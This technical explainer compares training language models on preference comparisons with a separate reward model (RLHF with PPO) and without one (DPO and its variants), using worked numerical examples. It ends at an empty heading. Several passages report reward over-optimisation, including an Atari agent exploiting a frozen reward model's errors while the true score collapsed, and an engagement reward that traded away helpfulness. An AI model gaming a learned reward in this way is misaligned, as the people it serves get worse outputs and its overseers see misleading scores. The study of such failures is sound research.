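# Training a language model on preferences with and without a separate reward model

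## How preference training works, and what it means to merge its two steps

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chatbot's language model. People (or often another language model) compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write the sort of response they preferred. This stage usually follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons can teach qualities that are hard to teach through examples, such as politeness, tone and safety. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these qualities rarely come down to one correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to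 write an ideal one.

The older way of using the comparisons takes two steps. A separate model learns to score responses, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Since 2023 many developers have used a single step that fits the language model to the comparisons directly. This is simpler and takes less compute, but it leaves no separate scoring model to test, inspect or reuse, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

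The two-step method came from robotics and games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips a second or two long and asking which was better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

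### The two stages

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response).

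Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and, as a simplification, only three responses are possible. A is correct but dull, B is wrong, and C is correct and clear. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the best response is the least likely.

In the first stage, the team trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from the fine-tuned language model by removing its last layer, which predicts tokens, and training it to output a single score. To collect pairs of responses with less work, they had each labeller rank between four and nine responses to a prompt and used every pair the ranking implied.

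Nobody tells the reward model what the right score is. It has only the pairs to go on, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works like the Elo ratings of chess players. It makes the probability that people prefer one response to another depend only on the difference between the two scores $r$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

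The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice the labeller actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the trained reward model gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Then A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, C beats A with the same probability, and C beats B with probability σ(2) = 0.88. A labeller who picks A over B adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 1.31. If 73% of labellers pick A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is 1. So the gap measures how reliably people prefer A to B, which may differ from how much better A is.

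Every method built on this set-up inherits two properties. First, the pairs determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues stress, so rewards of 11, 10 and 12 would fit our example equally well. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0. Second, a single scale of scores cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a case with three people who each rank three answers consistently. When their rankings are pooled, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce these results. The single-step method makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so this problem is no reason to favour either method.

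The second stage trains the policy, using prompts but no further human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes that response more likely if its score is above the average for the prompt and less likely if it is below. In the example, the reference model averages a reward of 0.9, so a sample of C (reward 2) raises C's probability and a sample of B (reward 0) lowers B's. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the average. PPO, which was used to train InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict it, while the newer GRPO averages the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

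Left at that, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model scores highest, mistakes included. Over-optimisation is the name for pushing so hard towards a learned reward that real quality falls while the score goes on rising. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy π maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

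The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of moving. For the three responses the sums are short:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
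| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference model) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

At β = 1, always answering C does worse than not training at all, and a mixture of answers does better than either. At β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect, and always answering C does much better than both. That is fine if C really is the best answer, but if the reward model has overrated C, the low β has removed most of the protection against that error.

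### What a team can do with a reward model before training a policy on it

Between the two stages, the team has a finished reward model that has not yet influenced the policy. The team can do at least four things with this model.

- It can score preference pairs kept out of training and count how often the higher score goes to the chosen response. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.
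- It can probe the reward model with responses written for the purpose: pad answer A with empty sentences, say, or add a compliment to the user, and see whether the score goes up.
- It can compare versions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, tracks a reward model through its own training on two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on an internal validation set. Performance rose steadily on all three.
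- It can replace the reward model, by fitting a new one to better or more recent comparisons, and leave the rest of the pipeline as it is.

Ouyang and colleagues also used reward scores to choose among versions of their supervised model. Validation loss was a poor guide because it got worse after one pass through the data, while reward scores and human ratings kept improving. They used the reward model to pick the winner of a contest between two of the authors to write the best prompt prefix for GPT-3.

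### Four things that "merging" can mean

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known single-stage method, usually called DPO. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. This quantity is the policy's implicit reward, while a reward model with its own weights and scoring output is an explicit one. If training raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.5, C's implicit reward at β = 1 is log 2.5, or 0.92. If the probability of B falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its implicit reward is −1.10. Fitting the implicit rewards to the preference pairs trains the policy directly, and the mathematics behind this substitution is the main argument that a separate reward model is unnecessary.

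DPO changed several things at once, four of which are worth distinguishing because people who argue about "merging" the reward model and the policy may mean any of them.

Merging the two steps can change the loss itself, by computing the reward from the policy's own probabilities. The score of a response then depends on how likely the policy is to produce it. With β and the reference model held fixed, correcting the score also changes the policy's behaviour, whereas an explicit reward model can change without affecting the policy.

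Merging the two steps may mean training in one stage instead of two. DPO has one stage, but so, in a sense, did the original robotics work. Christiano and colleagues kept the reward model and the policy in separate networks but trained them in parallel. The policy acted, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, the reward network learned from the comparisons, and the policy learned from the updated reward. The reward model was therefore not finished before the policy began training. A team that wants to approve a reward model before using it needs separate stages as well as separate weights.

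In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of stored pairs, and the policy generates nothing during training. Two-stage training also fits its reward model to stored pairs, but the policy then learns from its own current responses, known as on-policy data. The DPO loss does not require old data, though. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook with the same title as Liu and colleagues' survey, describes a variant called online DPO that samples from the current model, and another, D2PO, in which a reward model labels new responses during training. Zeng and colleagues trace DPO's weaknesses partly to the absence of the policy's own samples, and they suggest online DPO as a remedy. If they are right, some of the weakness that appears to come from giving up the reward model is due to training on old data.

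Finally, the judge and the policy may share weights. They do in DPO, where the implicit reward is calculated using the probability the policy assigns to a response. They also do in a self-judging model, which grades responses when prompted. But that model normally writes its grade as text, and the probability it assigns to the response isn't used directly. InstructGPT's reward model started as a copy of a fine-tuned language model and was then trained separately, so it and the policy had a common ancestor but shared no weights.

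The table places four common arrangements on these questions.

| Arrangement | Reward from the policy's own probabilities? | One training stage? | Fixed data? | Shared weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-stage training | No | No | For the reward model, yes; for the policy, no | No |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO repeated on fresh data labelled by a reward model | In the loss, yes; in the labels, no | No | No | Not with the model that labels |
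| Self-judging model | Usually no | Varies | Usually no | Yes |

Repeated DPO is hard to classify because it involves two rewards. An explicit reward model labels each new batch of pairs, and the loss then fits an implicit reward to those labels. A team can test the reward model before every round, as in two-stage training, even though DPO updates the policy.

### What developers do in 2026

Preference training is now one of several ways to train a language model after pre-training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides this work into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning against a program that checks the answer, such as a unit test. In much of mathematics and coding, checking programs have replaced the reward model, and they don't need to be trained. However, they cannot grade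 an essay or a piece of advice. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) describes the result as two largely disconnected tracks, with preference methods handling the open-ended tasks. Whether to keep a separate reward model is therefore mostly a question about open-ended tasks.

The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Their DPO data show how far the method has moved from human labelling. *Olmo 3* (2025) builds on the idea that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response, so it pairs good responses with deliberately poor ones. According to Lambert, the good ones come from a 32-billion-parameter model and the poor ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive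 Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in the Olmo 3 pipeline it studied, another 125,000 for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers, and 10,000 from longer conversations. GPT-4.1 therefore served as a separate judge for about half the data, although it did so before training began and the Olmo team did not build it.

NVIDIA's recent models keep the two stages separate. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA first trained a 235-billion-parameter language model as a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows much the same recipe. Its reward model reads two responses at a time, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both and ranks them. During training, it compares every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt in this way. An earlier NVIDIA model, Nemotron 4 340B, is on Lambert's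 list of prominent models trained with DPO or a variant, so even within one company, practice has not moved steadily towards merging the stages.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has instead put judge and policy in one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the model to judge and generate jointly, and reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. It is harder to tell how common each arrangement is across the industry. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs that several production systems, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, build written grading criteria into their training or data pipelines, but warns that developers often document these practices only in part.

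## The view that the separate reward model is unnecessary

Researchers who see no need for a separate reward model argue that a reward model and the best policy for it contain the same information about preferences, so anyone who has one can calculate the other. They also argue that skipping the reward model saves memory, computing time and engineering work. Rafailov and colleagues made both arguments in the paper that introduced DPO, subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

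### From reward to policy and back

The derivation starts from the objective of two-stage training, written here for a single prompt as a sum over all possible responses $y$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

The policy that maximises this sum has a simple formula, which reinforcement learning researchers knew long before DPO. Multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which favours high rewards, and divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

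$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

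Here is the calculation for the three answers about the blue sky, with β = 1:

| | A (correct, dull) | B (wrong) | C (correct, clear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 1.359 | 0.300 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability (divide by Z = 3.137) | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 |
| Log of optimal ÷ reference probability | −0.143 | −1.143 | 0.857 |

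The objective equals log Z = 1.143 at this optimum, just above the 1.141 for the earlier mixture of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the same formula gives C a probability of 0.9999.

With three responses this takes a minute by hand. A real language model can write far too many responses for anyone to add them all up, so nobody can calculate Z exactly, and two-stage training has to approach the optimum by sampling and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

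$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

This still contains Z. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

The probability that a labeller prefers A now depends only on quantities that two language models can supply. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's actual choice gives the DPO loss:

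$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0, each response in a pair has a 0.5 predicted probability of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. Each step raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighted by the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 1, and 0.73 if it is lower by 1. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weighting, the model could start producing nonsense.

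The log-ratios in the last row of the table preserve the differences between the rewards but not their absolute level. A's log-ratio exceeds B's by exactly 1, and C's exceeds A's by exactly 1, as in the original rewards, but each log-ratio is lower than its reward by log Z, which is 1.143. If the rewards had been 11, 10 and 12, the optimal policy and its log-ratios would have been the same.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. For any reward function, exactly one implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. Those constants can vary between prompts, so an implicit reward cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts. A reward model fitted to the same pairs cannot be relied on for such comparisons either, because each pair covers only one prompt.

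### Why a detour through a reward model should not help

The derivation shows that a team can do without the reward model. A second argument, from information theory, is that the reward model could not have contributed anything. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest statement of this argument, but presents it to set up a puzzle rather than to endorse it. The data-processing inequality implies that nothing calculated from a set of data can hold more information about the data's source than the data did. A reward model is calculated from preference pairs, so at best it preserves the information they hold about people's preferences. The second stage adds new responses but no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues also point out that, in principle, a team with a reward model could compute the optimal policy without sampling from the policy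 at all.

This argument applies to two routes that begin with the same pairs and the same pre-trained model. A reward model built from a larger language model, such as NVIDIA's for Nemotron 3 Nano, also brings in what the larger model learned in pre-training. A team can also train a reward model on pairs that it never uses to train the policy. Even when both routes begin with the same pairs and model, the inequality limits only how much information is available, so one route could still need less data or computing to extract it.

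Swamy and colleagues then prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods produce the same policy. Their Theorem 2.2 replaces the reference model with a bonus for varied output (entropy). The first method fits a reward model to the pairs, then finds the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy. The second fits a policy to the pairs directly, using the log-probability of a response as its score. If the reward models and the policies can express the same set of scoring functions, both methods minimise the same loss over the same set and so find the same function. The optimal policy for that function is the one the second method has already found. Theorem 2.3 restores the reference model and shows that two-stage training and DPO also produce the same policy.

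The theorems hold for any number of preference pairs, however narrow a range of responses they cover. They do make these assumptions:

- The reward models and the policies cover exactly the same scoring functions.
- Both teams optimise perfectly, in both stages where there are two.
- Each optimum is unique. Swamy and colleagues assume this for simplicity and say that the argument extends to sets of optima.
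- β equals 1.
- For Theorem 2.3, the network can represent the best DPO policy out of all possible policies, and also the best policy under the same loss with no reference model.

The first assumption is fairly close to normal practice, because teams often start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, as with InstructGPT. The two still differ in form, because a policy's score for a response has to be a sum of per-token log-probabilities, a constraint that a reward model doesn't have. When Swamy and colleagues matched the two routes as closely as they could, training with a reward model still gave better policies. They wrote their paper to explain this gap.

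Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, question the assumption of perfect optimisation. Real training runs stop early and restrain the size of the weights, and the exact link between DPO and the two-stage objective holds only without such constraints. Perfect optimisation can also be undesirable. Many public datasets have a single label for each pair. If one labeller chose A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, without limit and whatever the value of β. A fully optimised policy would never write B, regardless of the reference model. The loss for a separate reward model fitted to the same label also keeps falling as the gap widens. But the reward model's scores are finite when the team stops training it, and the KL penalty in the second stage can limit how far the policy follows them. In DPO, only early stopping and similar constraints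 limit the policy.

### What a team saves

Two-stage training with PPO involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the network that predicts average reward. DPO needs only the first two. A team can also run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and remove it from memory. According to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this cuts peak memory use by half. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write that two-stage training is often unstable and that it is slow mostly because it has to generate responses, a step that DPO skips. DPO's loss takes about four lines of code, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable.

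Rafailov and colleagues found no loss of quality with DPO in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, models completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. In another, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time.

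They also reported that DPO needed almost no tuning, but that claim has held up less well. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that people took until about the autumn of 2023 to work out the right data and settings, and that the best learning rates were surprisingly low. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning DPO and settled on a learning rate of 0.0000003, less than a third of the original default. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) write in *SimPO* that tuning is crucial for every method of this kind that they tried.

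DPO spread quickly once people knew which settings to use. Before then, many groups outside the large companies struggled to reproduce two-stage training, and most open models described as "aligned" had only supervised fine-tuning. An earlier single-stage method, SLiC-HF, had not caught on. Zephyr-β used DPO in October 2023, and Tülu 2 and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct followed. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still gives slightly better models, but recommends that most practitioners start with DPO because it is simple and the choice of data usually matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

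### Variants that remove more

If the reward model was dispensable, other parts of the pipeline might be too. Several later methods each remove something that DPO kept.

SimPO removes the reference model. Meng and colleagues object that DPO trains the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, while the finished policy generates text using only its own probabilities. Suppose training moves the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. At β = 1, C's implicit reward is 0.41 and A's is −0.11, so DPO ranks C first, but the policy generates A more often. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the policy gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

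They therefore use that average as the score. Taking an average matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each add up to −6.9, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each add up to −10.2, although the second response is the more likely one token for token. SimPO also requires the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\text{chosen}|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{chosen}) - \frac{\beta}{|\text{rejected}|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{rejected}) - \gamma\right)$$

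The bars in this loss stand for length in tokens. The loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data, and they report that the policy stayed close. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers.

However, half of the set-ups in these experiments still used a separate reward model, even though the SimPO loss does not contain one. For these, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and used an existing preference model, PairRM, to pick the best and the worst. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, gave significantly better results, and they used it for their best policy.

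ORPO removes the reference model and the separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses only and saw the probability of the rejected responses rise as well, because imitating good answers teaches a model the general style of both. They therefore add a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss that compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is an average probability per token. If p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and the penalty shrinks as their ratio rises above 4. ORPO halves the work of scoring each pair of responses because it runs one model over them, while DPO runs two. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a reward model that Hong and colleagues had trained for the comparison scored ORPO's answers above DPO's 42% of the time with a 125-million-parameter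 model and 71% of the time with a 1.3-billion-parameter one.

KTO keeps the reference model but replaces the pairs with single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, which are cheaper and easier to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO, that point is the average implicit reward of the policy's responses, which equals β times the KL divergence. For the optimal policy in our example it is 0.23, so C lies above it and A and B lie below. Training pushes desirable responses above the point and undesirable ones below it. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and with a good enough pre-trained model it worked without supervised fine-tuning.

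Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a simpler test of whether a learned reward helps. They gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained policies on these fixed scores with a variant of PPO that used only stored data. The results matched DPO's for every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. This supports the view that the exact reward values matter little. The evidence is limited, however, because no preference method improved much on supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a better reward had little to add.

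Hu and colleagues go furthest and drop the implicit reward too. In their method, EXPO, if 62.5% of people prefer A to B, the ideal policy writes A in 62.5% of the cases where it writes one of the two. Our reference model already does this, with probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. DPO would still raise the share to about 74% at β = 1, because it uses the preference to move the policy away from the reference model. EXPO instead fits the policy's own shares to people's choices, with the reference model as a separate influence. Two-stage training has the same optimum as DPO, so it would also raise the share to about 74%. The objection therefore applies to the objective that both methods share and gives no reason to bring the reward model back.

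### Reading the reward from a trained policy

Defenders of DPO argue that a team which skips the separate reward model still has a reward model to examine, because DPO trains one implicitly. Lambert calls it a common misunderstanding that DPO trains only a policy, and describes the reward model and the optimal policy as "two views of the same object". Rafailov and colleagues' published code returns the implicit rewards alongside the loss at every training step. A team can therefore use the trained policy to score a new pair of responses, as it could with a separate reward model. How often the better response gets the higher score has to be tested experimentally.

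Computing the score requires β and the log-probability of the whole response under both the trained policy and the reference model. Getting the policy's log-probability takes either the model's weights or an interface that returns probabilities for text the user supplies. The reference model must be the exact checkpoint that stayed frozen during training.

Errors in the reference model are the most damaging. With the correct reference model, the optimal policy in our example scores C above A by 1. Comparing the policy's probabilities without a reference model shrinks C's lead to 0.08. Using the wrong checkpoint as the reference can reverse the ranking of the two good answers. With one that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A scores 0.37 and C scores 0.16. A wrong β does less harm because it rescales all the scores without changing their order, but it does distort the predicted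 probabilities. With a β of 0.1 instead of 1, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers C to A is 52% when it should be 73%.

The right reference model is not always easy to identify after training. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they made one by training on the chosen responses. In models such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the reinforcement learning that follows DPO changes the policy's probabilities again. Recovering the reward that DPO fitted would require the checkpoints from immediately before and after the DPO stage.

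## The view that the reward model is worth keeping as a point of control and inspection

Developers who keep a reward model separate from the policy can change the balance between several scores, reject a scorer that fails a test, trace a fault to one score, and remove that score. The case for keeping a separate reward model rests on these abilities and is consistent with the mathematics behind DPO. A team using DPO can often do something similar, so the strength of the case depends on how much more work that takes and how late in training it happens.

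### Separating the goal from the behaviour

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published five years before DPO, argued that AI developers should separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, using a reward model for the what and reinforcement learning for the how. Developers who understand the reward model know what training pushes the policy towards. They can also assess the two parts separately, by checking the reward model against the user's judgements and the policy against the reward model. When a chatbot gives bad advice, these checks help show whether the reward model favours bad advice or the policy never learned to do what the reward model favours.

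To illustrate how the learned reward can be checked, Leike and colleagues reproduce results from nine Atari games that plot it against the game's real score. The two matched well in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert but poorly in others such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, so a developer could see which reward models to distrust. Open-ended tasks such as essay writing have no such score, so developers have to compare the reward with human judgements, which are also what the reward model learned from.

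In the Atari work, a new agent trained on a frozen reward model learned to exploit the model's errors, and the learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore want to train the reward model and the policy in parallel, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that people can correct such errors as they appear. This makes the reward model harder to approve than a frozen one, because the team has to test it again after each change.

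A separate reward model also lets a team measure another kind of fault, which Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap: the difference between the reward that developers supplied and the reward that the policy's behaviour appears to maximise. For a language model, a team could estimate the latter reward from the trained policy's log-ratios. Suppose a reward model scores C above A by 1, as in the blue-sky example, but after reinforcement learning at β = 1, C leads by only 0.3 in the log-ratios. Training has fallen short of the reward, and the team should check the optimiser before the reward model. After DPO, the log-ratios are the only reward, so the same comparison needs a separate scorer.

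Leike and colleagues also expect a reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than a policy, because they assume that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. (They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, unless the user also wants an explanation.) They do not test this inference, and large language models complicate it. NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano is larger than the policy it trains, so its internal workings are unlikely to be easier to follow. Its output is still easier to check, because people can compare a score with their own opinion of a response much faster than they can survey everything a policy might write.

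### Changing the weights

Developers want several things from a chatbot, and some of them conflict. Suppose two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, score two answers to a question about clearing a blocked drain. Answer A gives full instructions but no warnings, and scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Answer B gives less detail but explains the dangers of the chemicals, and scores 1 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. The team then takes a weighted average of each answer's two scores.

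| Weight on safety | Weight on helpfulness | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.15 | A |

The team can see this flip before any training run. It can also apply new weights to the stored scores of thousands of responses and list the prompts on which the preferred answer would change. How much the policy shifts depends on β. If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, moving the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.3 raises A's share of the two from 44% to 56% at β = 1, and from 8% to 92% at β = 0.1. The overall size of the weights matters too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

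Meta has tried reweighting on a live product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used three reward models. Two were trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The third estimated the chance that a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a response. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying the weight on Love while keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

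| Love weight | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Separate rewards let the team increase the weight on one aim without changing the others, and Love reactions rose each time. But the team found the acceptable setting by training and testing three policies, and a single training run used 256 H100 processors for one to two days. Each reward model also had its own set of prompts, so no response received a weighted sum of all three scores. The arithmetic for answers A and B would have given only a rough idea of the outcome.

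Under DPO, the work needed to make the same change depends on how the team labelled its data. If annotators gave one overall verdict on each pair, the dataset records which response they preferred, but not how strongly or because of which quality. To lower the weight on safety, the team then has to collect new labels.

A team with separate labels for helpfulness and safety can give the two datasets different weights in the DPO loss and train again. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this DPO loss weighting. With many labels for a pair, the result is close to that of weighting the rewards. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% of annotators would pick A for helpfulness and 18% would pick it for safety. The weighted average is 46% at a safety weight of 0.5 and 57% at 0.3, so the winner changes as before. With only one label from each dataset, the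 averages at the same weights are 50% and 70%. A single label doesn't show the size of the reward gap, so at a weight of 0.5 the loss favours neither answer. If the two datasets also have no examples in common, models get no joint supervision on the two aims and often fall back on uninformative refusals during safety training, according to *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026).

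Zhou and colleagues' method, MODPO, preserves the sizes of the gaps but needs reward models to do so. It runs DPO on the pairs for one objective and uses an explicit reward model for each of the others. The weighted score differences from these models enter the loss as a margin. In the example, the policy's implicit reward would favour A by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25, which is A's lead in the last row of the first table. Every new set of weights needs another training run, as in two-stage training, but Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO uses about a third as much computation as reinforcement learning.

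Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use neither reward models nor retraining. They train one policy for each objective, with DPO or a similar method, and combine the policies when the chatbot generates text. For each candidate token, they raise each policy's probability to the power of that policy's weight, multiply the results and pick the token with the highest product. The same multiplication reproduces the weighted rewards exactly when applied to whole answers. At β = 1 and a safety weight of 0.3, it multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.25), just as the weighted rewards would. It is only approximate when applied token by token. In tests with one policy trained for better answers and another for safer ones, the method generally beat averaging the two models' parameters and did slightly worse than MODPO. Its main drawback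 is memory use, because every policy has to be loaded while the chatbot runs.

A team can adjust the balance between aims if it has kept a separate signal for each, whether a reward model, a labelled dataset or a policy. A single DPO run on overall verdicts doesn't provide a separate signal for each aim.

### Refusing to train on a faulty reward

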